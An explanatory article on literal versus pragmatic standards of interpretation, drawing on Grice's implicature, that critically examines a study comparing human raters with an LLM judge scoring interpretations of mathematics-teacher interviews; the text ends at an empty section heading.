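# Literal and pragmatic standards in human and LLM judgments of interpretation

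## Literal meaning, implied meaning and automated judging

Literal and pragmatic standards are two ways of deciding whether an interpretation of someone's words is supported. A literal standard allows only what the speaker stated and what logically follows from it. A pragmatic standard also allows what a competent reader would infer from the words and their context. Anyone who grades a paraphrase, a summary or a reading of an interview faces this choice, and the grader is now often an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score another system's output against a written criterion. Human raters score the same kind of output, usually with some training and a rubric that sets out the written criteria, score levels and examples to apply.

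People and LLM judges can differ on whether to judge an interpretation by the literal or the implied meaning of what was said. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of interpretations of interviews with mathematics teachers. They reported that the LLM judge marked down inferences the human raters accepted, but gave full marks to some responses that did little more than stay on topic. Explaining this pattern requires some vocabulary from the philosophy of language and a rough idea of how automated scoring works.

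### What a speaker says and what a speaker implies

The usual starting point is *Logic and Conversation* (1975), in which the philosopher H. P. Grice separates what a speaker says from what the speaker is getting at. In his example, two people are talking about a friend who now works in a bank. One asks how he is getting on, and the other replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison literally means only that the friend has not been to prison, but the speaker may be suggesting that he is the type to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are crooks. Grice coined the verb "implicate" for getting something across in this way, and "implicature" for what the speaker gets across.

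"Saying", in this sense, stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, but it still depends on context. Someone who hears "He is in the grip of a vice" has to work out who "he" is, when the speaker uttered the sentence, and whether the man has a bad habit or has caught his hand in a tool. So a reader who applies a literal standard still has to interpret the sentence. The standard only limits what the reader may add after answering those questions.

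Grice explained how hearers get from a speaker's words to the implicature by treating conversation as largely cooperative. Under his Cooperative Principle, speakers expect one another to contribute what the exchange calls for at that point. He spelled this out in maxims under four headings. Speakers should be as informative as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). When a remark taken literally would break a maxim, the hearer looks for an implied meaning on which the speaker is still being cooperative.

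In Grice's example, a driver standing beside a stopped car says, "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage was open and had petrol to sell, or at least might be open, so the passer-by implicates this. Grice insisted that the hearer must be able to derive the implicature by argument from the conventional meaning of the words, the Cooperative Principle, the context and shared background knowledge. A meaning that can only be grasped by intuition does not count as a conversational implicature.

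This requirement may be the most useful part of the paper for grading. A licensed inference is one that the source and its context give a competent reader good reason to draw, and Grice's procedure shows what such a reason looks like. Content added without such a reason is an unsupported addition.

The recipe does not always give a single answer. Grice allowed that several explanations may fit a remark equally well, and that the list of them may be open-ended, which makes the implicature indeterminate too. Two careful readers of the remark about prison could write down different interpretations and both be able to defend them.

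### Entailment, presupposition and the cancellation test

Entailment is the strictest relation between a sentence and what a reader may take from it. Zakkou (2025), in *Entailed conversational implicatures*, uses the classical definition, on which one sentence entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. For example, "Hannah has put the shot more than 24 metres" entails "Someone has put the shot more than 24 metres", and a reader can tell this without knowing anything about Hannah.

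A presupposition is something the speaker marks as already taken for granted. Anyone who says "China has stopped stockpiling metals" takes it for granted that China used to stockpile them. The standard test for a presupposition is whether it remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) applies this test to "It's the knave that stole the tarts". Speakers who say "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" or ask "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still take it for granted that somebody stole the tarts. The original sentence also entails that the knave did something illegal, but the negation and the question do not.

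Presuppositions are hard to judge by a literal standard when they occur in questions. A plain assertion usually entails what it presupposes, but an interviewer who asks "Why did you stop using the app?" asserts nothing and still takes for granted that the teacher once used it. Interview transcripts are full of questions, so anyone who defines support as "stated or entailed" has to decide separately how to treat them.

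Implicatures differ from both in that they can be cancelled. Grice pointed out that the speaker can do this explicitly, by adding a clause, or the context can do it. *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test* (Blome-Tillmann, 2008) quotes a sharper wording from Grice, that one may add "but not p" or "I do not mean to imply that p" to the original words. "The knave stole most of the tarts" normally suggests that he left a few. The speaker can add "in fact, he stole them all" without contradiction, but cannot sensibly add "but there was no knave".

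The cancellability test has known problems. Blome-Tillmann discusses a case from Matthew Weiner in which Alice is sprawled across two seats on a crowded train, and Sarah, who is standing, says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room. If Sarah adds "not that you should make room, I'm just curious", she uses the right form of words for cancelling but is only ruder, without cancelling the implicature. Blome-Tillmann repairs the test by requiring only that an implicature be explicitly cancellable in some context, and this one is. Allott (2018) is more guarded in *Conversational implicature*, writing that none of the properties implicatures typically have gives a fail-safe test.

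Grice's test has a further limit that bears directly on grading, which is that it states only a necessary condition. If a speaker could never withdraw some piece of content, it is not merely an implicature. But being able to withdraw it proves very little, because a speaker can also deny a wild guess without contradiction.

### One sentence, four interpretations

Suppose a teacher has finished marking an exam, a colleague asks how it went, and the teacher answers, "Some of the students passed." Here are four interpretations a reader might write down.

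| Interpretation | What it is | If the teacher adds the opposite | Literal standard | Pragmatic standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number of the students got a pass. | Restatement | Contradiction | Supported | Supported |
| Not every student failed. | Entailment | Contradiction | Supported | Supported |
| Not all of the students passed. | Licensed inference | No contradiction | Unsupported | Supported |
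| The exam was badly designed. | Speculation | No contradiction | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The two standards differ only on "Not all of the students passed". Kang (2026) explains in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* that "some" is literally compatible with "all", though people typically take it to mean "not all". This inference relies on Quantity. The colleague wants to know the result, and "All of the students passed" would have been just as easy to say and more informative. A cooperative teacher who believed it would have said it, so presumably the teacher does not believe it. The teacher has marked every paper and is therefore in a position to know.

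No comparable chain of reasoning leads from the teacher's words to the conclusion that the exam was badly designed. That conclusion may well be true, but the words fit a hard exam, a lazy class or a flu outbreak equally well, and nothing in the exchange favors one explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an extreme case in which a speaker says "Some athletes smoke" and thereby means that some physically fit people will develop bladder cancer. One can see how the thought might arise, but people don't use that sentence to convey it.

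Cancellation does not distinguish these last two interpretations, since the teacher could deny either one without contradiction. They differ in how well the context supports them, so the verdict can change with the context. If the teacher is halfway through the pile, "Some of the students passed" gives a reader no reason to think that anyone failed. It conveys only that the teacher does not yet know about the rest, and "Not all of the students passed" becomes an unsupported addition. If the colleague instead asks, "So was the new exam a good idea?", and the teacher sighs and says, "Well, some of the students passed," doubts about the exam become a licensed inference. The words are almost the same in all three scenes, so a rater who saw only the sentence could not know which scene it came from.

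### Sharing words with the source

Surface alignment means sharing words, topic or format with the source or the task, whether or not the meaning comes through. An interpretation can have a great deal of surface alignment and still fail the literal standard completely, so reading literally is not the same as sticking to the wording.

"Some of the students passed the tests" and "The students passed some of the tests" contain the same seven words. If three students out of thirty passed every test and the others passed none, the first sentence is true and the second is false. A reader who wrote down one as an interpretation of the other would misstate the source using only its words. A sentence can also follow logically from another without sharing any of its words, as "Not everybody failed" follows from "Some of the students passed."

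Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the stretches of words that two texts share, are more or less designed to measure surface alignment. A language model can in principle do better because it can detect that the two sentences about the tests differ, but whether a particular judge does so is an empirical question.

A literal standard can also accept interpretations that leave out too much. "The teacher talks about students' results" is on topic and adds nothing false, so it passes easily, but it says almost nothing about what the teacher meant. Because a literal standard only checks for additions, a rubric needs another criterion to catch omissions.

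### How an LLM judge produces a score

In a typical set-up, a generator model produces responses and an evaluator model scores them. AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge* describes this arrangement in Bedrock, the Amazon service that Han and colleagues used. The user picks the metrics, such as faithfulness or coherence, and each metric has its own prompt for the evaluator.

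That prompt is a template containing the criterion, often with a description of each score level, and slots that the software fills for each item with the task the generator received and the output it produced. The source usually has no slot of its own and reaches the judge only as part of the generator's original prompt. If that prompt included only one line of an interview, the judge sees only that line. Users can also write their own criterion. AWS's *Create a prompt for a custom metric* gives the example of checking a response against a style guide, with the levels Poor, Acceptable and Good.

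The judge model returns a short explanation and a label. For Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* lists five possible faithfulness labels, from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful", and maps them to the whole numbers from 0 to 4. Bedrock then normalises the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a judge received the teacher's remark and the interpretation "Not all of the students passed", and returned the label "some is faithful" with the explanation that the source does not state that anyone failed. The label maps to 1, which is divided by 4 to give a score of 0.25. On the 1-to-5 scale used for human ratings, that score becomes 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. A human rater who thought the inference was obviously right might have given the interpretation a 5.

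The mapping from labels to decimals treats the step from "none" to "some" as equal to the step from "most" to "all". This equal spacing is a convention, not something the judge measured. The judge's explanation is a useful clue to the standard it applied, but it is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at its label.

Other designs split the criterion into small questions. Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, graded how models reasoned about sentences such as "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up", which presupposes that John has a sister. Their judge received the context (where there was one), the sentence, the presupposition and the model's reasoning. It answered 52 or 59 yes/no questions, depending on the condition, and the score was the share of yes answers. A checklist like this fixes the standard in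 advance and makes it easier to see where a response lost marks.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a human rater and an LLM judge each score the four interpretations of the teacher's remark from 1 to 5, and the instruction was to say what the teacher meant. These numbers are invented:

| Interpretation | Human rater | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| A number of the students got a pass. | 3 | 5 |
| Not every student failed. | 2 | 4 |
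| Not all of the students passed. | 5 | 2 |
| The exam was badly designed. | 1 | 1 |

Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, compares only the order of the items. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Here the squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 0.4. The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports closer agreement, with a ρ of 0.92 between the ratings of human annotators and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No system's rank differed by more than one place between the two rankings.

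Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. The gaps in the table are 2, 2, 3 and 0, so it comes to 1.75 points. It can lead to a quite different conclusion from ρ. A judge that scored everything one point below the human rater would have a perfect ρ of 1 and a mean absolute error of 1.

When several raters score the same items on a numerical scale, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from noise and disagreement among the raters. Researchers report it for a single rater or for the average of several. The ICC for the average is always higher because individual raters' errors partly cancel out. If the ICC for a single rater is 0.5, for example, the ICC for the mean of three raters is (3 × 0.5)/(1 + 2 × 0.5), or 0.75. Some versions, including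 the one Han and colleagues used, ignore constant differences in severity, so a rater who is always a point harsher than the others does not lower the ICC.

The ICC also gives partial credit for scores that are close but not identical, unlike a simple count of identical scores. In *SparkMe* (2026), a study of automated interviewing, three annotators rated how well sets of interview notes covered a topic, and all three gave the same score to only 39% of the sets. That figure can understate agreement because it counts scores of 4, 4 and 5 as disagreement, just as it does 1, 3 and 5.

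Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort items into categories, such as "supported" and "unsupported", and corrects for chance agreement. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The correction can be large. Azin and colleagues had two linguistics students answer the checklist questions for a sample of outputs, and the students agreed 89% of the time. If each student had said yes to half the questions, chance agreement would have been 50% and κ would be 0.78. If each had said yes to 90% of the questions, chance agreement would have been 82% and κ would be about 0.39.

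## The teacher-interview study that reported the asymmetry

Han and colleagues wanted to help qualitative researchers who interpret interviews choose between language models. They objected that researchers often adopt whichever model is at hand without comparing it with others. Human raters can compare models but are slow, so they tested whether an LLM judge could do some of the work. They found the asymmetry in the last of their three analyses, which closely examined the cases where people and the judge disagreed most.

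### Models, judge and raters

The study used 712 excerpts from interviews with eight school mathematics teachers. Five models each wrote a one-sentence interpretation of every excerpt: Cohere's Command R+, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen 3-32B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, then judged all 3,560 interpretations on five ready-made Bedrock metrics: Faithfulness, Correctness, Coherence, Harmfulness and Stereotyping.

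Four trained raters scored 60 of the interpretations, twelve from each model, from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The authors rotated the raters so that three scored each output. Interpretive accuracy was the extent to which the output "captures the speaker's intended meaning". For nuance preservation, a good response had to reflect "layered meaning, implied intentions, or contextual subtleties beyond the literal text", and the rubric described a poor one as "generic, surface-level". Interpretive coherence was whether the sentence was clear, concise and well formed.

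A rater who followed this rubric could not give full marks to a bare paraphrase when the speaker had clearly implied something more. The judge never received the rubric, and this difference in criteria may explain much of what the study found.

Each rated output had nine human ratings (three people, three criteria), which the authors averaged into a composite. They put the judge's scores on the same 1-to-5 scale and averaged Faithfulness, Correctness and Coherence. They left out Harmfulness and Stereotyping because both were negatively related to the human criteria. That is an odd reason, since high scores on these metrics are bad and should correlate negatively with quality if the metrics are useful. But leaving them out made little difference, because the judge found almost nothing harmful or stereotyped in the interpretations.

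### Scores by model

| Model | Human accuracy | Human nuance | Human coherence | Human composite | Judge Faithfulness | Judge Correctness | Judge Coherence | Judge composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.83 | 3.53 | 4.78 | 4.05 (1st) | 4.57 | 4.89 | 5.000 | 4.82 (3rd) |
| Qwen 3-32B | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4.83 | 3.94 (2nd) | 4.85 | 4.96 | 5.000 | 4.94 (1st) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.25 | 3.22 | 4.86 | 3.78 (3rd) | 4.82 | 4.96 | 4.994 | 4.92 (2nd) |
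| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.61 | 3.08 | 4.06 | 3.58 (4th) | 3.73 | 3.82 | 4.882 | 4.14 (5th) |
| Command R+ | 3.25 | 3.03 | 4.17 | 3.48 (5th) | 4.25 | 4.37 | 4.997 | 4.54 (4th) |

The study's main correlation compares the human and judge composite rankings. Subtracting the judge's rank from the human rank gives −2 for GPT-5.1, 1 for Qwen, 1 for Llama, −1 for Gemini and 1 for Command R+. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/(5 × 24) = 0.60, as the authors report.

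Five models make ten pairs, and people and the judge agree on which model is better in seven of them. Six of those seven pairs match one of the top three models against one of the bottom two. The judge agrees with people on only one of the four pairs within the top three or within the bottom two, Qwen over Llama.

The judge's composite was higher than the human composite for every model, by an average of 0.91 points. Subtracting 0.91 from each of the judge's composites would reduce the mean absolute error to about 0.19, so at the level of model averages the judge was mostly just lenient. Even on Faithfulness, the metric on which the judge marked down inferences that people liked, every model's average score was above its human composite.

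Among the single metrics, the judge's Coherence score correlated most strongly with the human composite (.67), and the authors call it the most reliable automated estimate of overall quality. This is hard to accept because the judge gave the maximum Coherence score to 59 of the 60 outputs that people also rated. AWS's *Anthropicv2Claude 3.5 Sonnet* prints the prompts for the second version of that model, and the Coherence prompt tells the judge to give the top label by default when a response requires no reasoning. This likely explains the scores, since a one-sentence interpretation of a remark often requires no reasoning that the judge could see.

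The averages over all 712 excerpts are hardly more informative. GPT-5.1 and Qwen never lost a point on Coherence. The rounded averages imply that Command R+ lost two points in total and Llama lost four, so the order of these four models depends on six points across 2,848 outputs. The authors noticed the ceiling and left Coherence out when they searched for disagreements between people and the judge.

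Faithfulness correlated only weakly with human interpretive accuracy (ρ = .21), the measure one would expect it to track. Its correlation with human interpretive coherence, which is mostly about whether the sentence reads well, was .90. This pattern fits a judge that favors sentences that read well over correct interpretations, though five models are too few to establish it.

### Four excerpts

For the third analysis, the authors calculated the difference between each output's human composite and its Faithfulness or Correctness score, then read the judge's explanations for the outputs with the largest differences. They print four cases, with the texts shortened.

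| Excerpt | Model's interpretation | What the speaker said | Human composite | Judge's score | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 693 | "The interviewer is astonished by how much" | "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | 4.89 | 2.00 (Faithfulness) | "Introduces information not explicitly stated." |
| 86 | "The system's unreliability was a source of frustration" | "Because it gave me a negative, and then some support" | 4.22 | 2.00 (Faithfulness) | "Adds interpretation beyond original content." |
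| 153 | "The speaker describes extensive experience as an educator" | "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | 2.22 | 5.00 (Faithfulness) | "Faithful to the speaker's statement." |
| 710 | "The interviewee discusses professional development" | "So we're talking about a PD that" | 2.44 | 5.00 (Correctness) | "Accurately summarizes the speaker's point." |

Excerpt 693 is the clearest of the four. Its average of 4.89 over nine ratings comes from eight fives and one four, so the raters had almost no doubts. The judge gave it 2.00, the score for the label "some is faithful". The interviewer never says "I am astonished", but "oh my god, that's a lot" is hard to read naturally in any other way.

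The interpretation of excerpt 86 goes further, adding that a system was unreliable and that the speaker found this frustrating. The fragment states neither idea explicitly. The raters scored this interpretation slightly lower than the one for excerpt 693, but still gave it 4.22. Someone who has only the printed fragment can't really tell whether they were right, because the fragment doesn't identify what "it" was.

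In the other two cases, the judge gave the higher score. The authors describe the interpretation of excerpt 153 as close to the original's topic but thin in meaning, though "extensive experience" also looks like an unsupported addition. In excerpt 710, according to the authors, the speaker was only acknowledging a change of topic, so an interpretation that reports the interviewee discussing professional development ("PD" in the excerpt) treats that acknowledgment as a substantive point. The judge could not mark such a response down slightly because Correctness has only three labels, which convert to 1, 3 and 5 on the human scale.

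The authors conclude from these cases that Faithfulness scoring "penalized pragmatic inference and over-rewarded surface alignment". They add that the disagreements reflected different standards rather than chance.

The judge's explanations support this reading of the individual cases. Both low scores were attributed to content that went beyond the words, as expected under a literal standard. But sorting 60 outputs by the size of the disagreement will put large disagreements at the top of the list in any case, and the authors don't report how many outputs fit either pattern. They also don't report a correlation across the 60 outputs, which would have tested the judge more directly than any comparison of five averages. Outsiders can't calculate either figure, because the interviews contain identifying information and the authors could release only their analysis scripts.

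The published averages limit how common one of the patterns could have been. An output with a Faithfulness score of 2 or lower is at least three points below the maximum of 5, so the share of such outputs cannot exceed (5 − mean)/3. This limit is about 5% for Qwen, 6% for Llama, 14% for GPT-5.1, 25% for Command R+ and 42% for Gemini, and it includes outputs that deserved their low scores. For Qwen and Llama, at least, penalties as severe as those in excerpts 693 and 86 must have been uncommon. Milder penalties, where the judge gave a 3 or a 4 to an interpretation worth a 5, could have been more frequent.

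There is no comparable limit on undeserved high scores. Most models averaged close to 5, so the judge often gave top marks, and we can't tell from the averages how many of those marks people would have disputed.

Chance may also partly explain the four cases. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that LLM judges are often inconsistent when they rescore the same output, and almost arbitrary in the worst cases. Han and colleagues report a single judge score per output and metric. Selecting the largest gaps tends to pick out outputs that the judge happened to score unusually high or low. If they had run excerpt 693 through the judge ten times and got "some is faithful" nine times, the case for a stable literal standard would be much stronger.

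### Five models, twelve outputs each

The study's p-value for the correlation of .60 is .28, meaning that two unrelated rankings would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, about 28% of the time. The .28 matches a standard approximation that works poorly with so few items. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders. Of these, 21 agree with the human ranking at least as well as the judge's did, and another 21 reverse it at least as strongly, so the exact p-value is 42/120, or .35.

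A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −.6 to .97, which rules out very little. Leaving out one model at a time gives ρ values from .40 to .80. The highest value comes from leaving out GPT-5.1, which people ranked first and the judge ranked third.

The study reports two correlations of .90 with p = .04, one between Faithfulness and human coherence and the other between Correctness and human coherence. Faithfulness and Correctness rank the five models in the same order, so this is one finding reported twice. Its exact p-value is .083. With five models and no ties, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal gives an exact p-value below .05. The study also tested twenty pairs of scores, so one or two strong correlations would not be surprising even if the scores were unrelated.

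Small numbers of models are common in such studies, and even larger studies can produce imprecise correlations. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, analysed two datasets with 16 and 25 summarization systems, and 100 human-rated summaries per system. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that counts pairs as described above. For one common metric, ROUGE-2, the 95% interval on the first dataset ran from −.09 to .84. Han and colleagues had fewer than a third as many models and about an eighth as many rated outputs per model.

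Twelve outputs per model is very few. The composites of GPT-5.1 and Qwen, first and second in the human ranking, correspond to totals of 437 and 426 points over 108 ratings each, a gap of 11 points. Gemini and Command R+, at the bottom, are also 11 points apart. If the raters had scored one of Command R+'s twelve outputs a point and a half higher on every criterion, it would have finished ahead of Gemini.

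The gap between first and last is only somewhat less fragile. Suppose the composite scores of individual outputs have a standard deviation of 0.8, which seems plausible given that the four printed cases range from 2.22 to 4.89. The mean of twelve outputs then has a standard error of 0.23, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of about 0.33. GPT-5.1 beat Command R+ by 0.57, which is less than two standard errors.

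The model comparison puts average human scores for twelve outputs next to average judge scores for 712. The judge's Coherence average for Command R+ is 4.997, which only makes sense as an average over all 712 outputs. Twelve whole-number scores that aren't all 5 can average at most 4.917.

This is defensible for comparing rankings. Deutsch and colleagues recommend it because people who use an automatic metric usually run it on everything. Scoring the full set also narrowed their confidence intervals by 51% on one dataset and 16% on the other. But it does not reduce the noise in the human rankings. When they redrew the human-rated documents at random, even with 100 per system, the resulting human rankings agreed with one another only up to a τ of about .80 to .85.

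The mismatch is a bigger problem for the error of 0.91. If the twelve rated outputs were harder than average, or included more of a model's weak interpretations, part of the gap between people and the judge would come from the choice of outputs. Comparing people and the judge on the same 60 outputs would have removed this problem. The authors must have had those scores, since they used them to find the large disagreements.

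Model-level correlations are also weak evidence about individual interpretations. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives an example from machine translation, where BLEU had a correlation above .9 with human scores for whole systems but below .5 for single segments of text. A researcher who wants to know whether a particular interpretation of a teacher is good needs evidence at the level of single interpretations.

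The reliability (ICC) of a single human rater was .545 for accuracy and .492 for both nuance and coherence. Averaging three raters raised it to .782 and .744, which the authors call "good" and "acceptable". They cite guidelines by Koo and Li. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* gives those guidelines' cut-offs as below .5 for poor, .5 to .75 for moderate and .75 to .9 for good. By those cut-offs, the reliability of one person's nuance rating is slightly too low to be "moderate", and that of the three-rater average is "moderate". These averages are usable, but some of the disagreement between people and the judge must come from noise in the human scores.

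Even these figures are approximate, because the raters rotated, with three of the four scoring each item. According to *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (2025), the standard calculation suits designs in which every item has its own set of raters or the same raters score every item, and this study used neither design.

The study's ICC also ignores constant differences in how harshly raters score. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise also computing the version that counts these differences, because a gap between the two versions is a sign of systematic bias. In this study, a rater who was a point harsher than the rest would lower the scores of only the outputs they rated, by a third of a point each. The top two models are only a tenth of a point apart, so an uneven rotation of raters could change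 their order.

### Cut-off answers from Gemini

Some of Gemini's interpretations broke off mid-sentence, probably because the study limited each response to 512 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is plenty for one sentence, but Gemini 2.5 Pro first generates hidden "thinking" tokens, which may have used up much of the limit. According to Google, users cannot disable thinking in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its default allowance is 8,192 tokens.

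The hidden tokens count towards the limit. In *Incomplete text output*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of the related Gemini 2.5 Flash set a 200-token limit and got back "The root cause is inconsis". The reply explained that the limit covers both the thinking and the visible answer. In *Gemini 2.5 API bug*, another user describes Gemini 2.5 Pro stopping after a few tokens, apparently for the same reason.

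This would explain Gemini's odd profile. People ranked it last for coherence, which unfinished sentences damage most, but third for accuracy, ahead of Llama and Command R+. The judge scored it lowest on all three metrics in the composite. Gemini lost 84 points on Coherence across the 712 excerpts, while the other four models lost six in total. People and the judge may both have been marking down broken sentences. If so, their agreement about Gemini is weak evidence of how either judges interpretation. Without Gemini, the correlation between the composites drops from .60 to .40.

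A researcher could have avoided the problem by raising the limit or restricting the thinking. Google Cloud's *Thinking* lists 128 tokens as the minimum thinking allowance for this model. Using that minimum would have left most of the 512 tokens for the answer.

### Using a judge to eliminate weak models

The paper's main practical advice is to use an LLM judge to eliminate weak candidate models. A researcher would run the judge on all the candidates, discard the weakest (the bottom two, in this study), and have people rate only the rest. The paper also recommends dropping the two safety metrics and reading the judge's explanations to find out what it rewards.

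The results offer some support for this. The judge agreed with the human composites on all six pairs that set a top-three model against a bottom-two model, but it did badly on the closer comparisons. This is consistent with Deutsch and colleagues' findings that metrics look much better when systems differ widely in quality, and that a difference of less than half a point on ROUGE-1 had almost no relation to human preferences. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews comparisons in which LLM judges correlated with people better than older metrics did, but only to a low or moderate degree, which may well be enough to identify a very weak model.

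It's less clear that this study contained an asymmetry. A judge ranking the models at random would have had a one in ten chance of picking the same bottom two as the human raters, and one of those two probably scored badly because of a bad setting. The human composites also depend on weighting the three criteria equally. A researcher who cared mainly about accuracy would have seen the judge eliminate Gemini, the third most accurate model, and keep Llama, which tied with Command R+ as the least accurate.

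The asymmetry is another reason for caution, because a judge that tends to mark down inferences people value may eliminate the model that draws the most of them. GPT-5.1 had the highest human score for nuance and the highest human composite, yet the judge ranked it below Qwen and Llama. It survived because the authors cut only two models, and if they had cut three, it would have been eliminated before people rated it.

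An error at this stage is also hard to notice, since no one looks at the discarded models again. The authors write that elimination involves no "loss of interpretive rigor", which is too strong for a result from five models. In their study, elimination would have saved the raters a modest amount of work, sparing them 24 of the 60 outputs or allowing them to score 20 outputs instead of 12 for each of the three remaining models. Reading a dozen outputs from a model before discarding it would use up some of that saving, but would have revealed Gemini's unfinished sentences within a few minutes.

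## How the written criterion sets the standard

Han and colleagues attribute the largest disagreements to people and the judge holding different interpretive standards. But their instructions also differed. The raters used a rubric the authors wrote for interpretation, while the judge used prompts Amazon wrote for any task a customer might bring. This is a criterion mismatch, a gap between the standard a score should reflect and the standard the rater or judge received. Amazon publishes these prompts, so anyone can check how much of the asymmetry the wording could have produced.

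Han and colleagues name their judge only as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", but AWS offers two versions of that model, from June and October 2024, as separate judges. The wording discussed below comes from AWS's page for the October version. AWS words some prompts differently for different judges, so the study's judge may have received a slightly different prompt.

### Whether inference counts as faithful

AWS describes Faithfulness differently on different pages. *Use metrics to understand model performance* lists it as a check for information not found in the prompt. By that description, "Not all of the students passed" fails, because the teacher never said it. On its pages for individual judges, such as Claude Opus 4.5, AWS adds that the information must also be something that "cannot be inferred easily" from the prompt. That would allow the inference about the exam, and surely also the astonishment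 in "oh my god, that's a lot".

The judge receives neither description. It must check whether the answer contains hallucinations or contradicts the input, and then assess how much of the answer's information is faithful to the available context. Its prompt doesn't mention inference. But AWS counts an unverifiable claim as a hallucination only if it contradicts the context or if the task demands a response based on the context, as summarization does. In other tasks, the model may draw on its own knowledge.

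Before judging any inference, the judge has to decide whether interpreting an interview excerpt is a task like summarization. If the judge decides it is, any claim that goes beyond the excerpt is suspect, and AWS gives no test for telling a sound inference from an invention. That would explain the low scores of excerpts 693 and 86. If the judge decides it isn't, any claim that doesn't contradict the excerpt is acceptable. "The speaker describes extensive experience as an educator" would then get full marks, as it did in excerpt 153, because nothing in "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" contradicts it.

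A judge that applied a literal standard to some items and a pragmatic standard to others would produce both halves of the asymmetry without a stable preference for literal meaning. The short explanations that Han and colleagues print can't show whether this happened, but running the judge on the same items several times might.

The wording can't fully explain the low scores, though. The judge's input normally includes the generator's task, which in this study was to convey what the speaker was trying to express, "not repeat or summarize the exact wording". A response that stuck to the stated content would have failed that task. If this instruction reached the judge, it gave the judge good reason to accept inferences, yet in the printed cases the judge still objected that the content was "not explicitly stated". AWS's Faithfulness prompt allows a literal standard but doesn't contain the word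 "explicit", so the judge added that requirement itself.

In AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, the prompt for Completeness without a reference answer tells the judge not to penalize "reasonable assumptions or interpretations" that fill gaps in the question, and to go by intent over literal phrasing. That instruction concerns how a response reads the user's question, but a similar sentence about the source would have settled how the judge should read it for Faithfulness. AWS also advises customers who write their own judge prompts to include concrete examples of each score level, but its Faithfulness prompt has five labels and no examples.

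### Correctness without a reference and Coherence without reasoning

To judge correctness, AWS uses one prompt when the customer supplies a reference answer and another when there is none. Han and colleagues describe no reference interpretations, so the second prompt presumably applied. As AWS prints it, this prompt describes its input as a question, a candidate response and a reference response, and defines a correct candidate as one with "the same semantic information as the reference response", but it has slots only for the question and the candidate.

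A judge in this position has to compare the candidate with something else. It could use the interview excerpt as the reference, in which case a sentence that repeats the excerpt's topic would look correct and an interpretation that adds to it might not. Or it could compare the candidate with its own interpretation. The explanation for excerpt 710, "Accurately summarizes the speaker's point", is consistent with both approaches. Whatever the judge did, its score did not reflect a written criterion, and a researcher who saw only the column heading "Correctness" could not tell that.

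The Coherence prompt defaults to "Yes," which probably explains the near-constant scores. It is also narrower than the human raters' criterion of the same name. Han and colleagues' definition of the metric, which they credit to AWS, includes clarity and the organization of ideas, much like the human criterion, but the prompt covers only whether arguments follow from one another. A sentence that breaks off halfway contains no bad argument, so people can rate it poorly while the judge still answers "Yes." This may be why Gemini's unfinished sentences lowered its scores from the human raters much more than its scores from the judge.

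### What the judge could see

The generators received the full conversation, and the human raters could consult the transcript around each excerpt. Han and colleagues don't say what the judge received. For the three models that ran inside Bedrock, the judge should have received whatever part of the conversation was in the generator's prompt, because Bedrock copies that prompt into the judge's prompt.

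Gemini and GPT-5.1 ran outside Bedrock, and the authors uploaded the models' responses. In that mode, AWS skips the generation step and evaluates the data the customer provides, so the judge saw the prompt text that the authors put in the file. If that text left out the conversation surrounding the excerpts, the judge had less context for these two of the five models. One of them, GPT-5.1, was the model the judge ranked furthest below its human ranking.

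A reader of excerpt 86 who knows from earlier turns that "it" was a program giving inconsistent answers may have good reason to infer that the speaker found the program unreliable and frustrating. If the judge saw only the fragment, its low score would be defensible even under a pragmatic standard, and the case would be evidence about the effect of missing context. Excerpt 693 depends much less on the surrounding turns, so it is better evidence of a literal reading.

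### Prompts for newer judges

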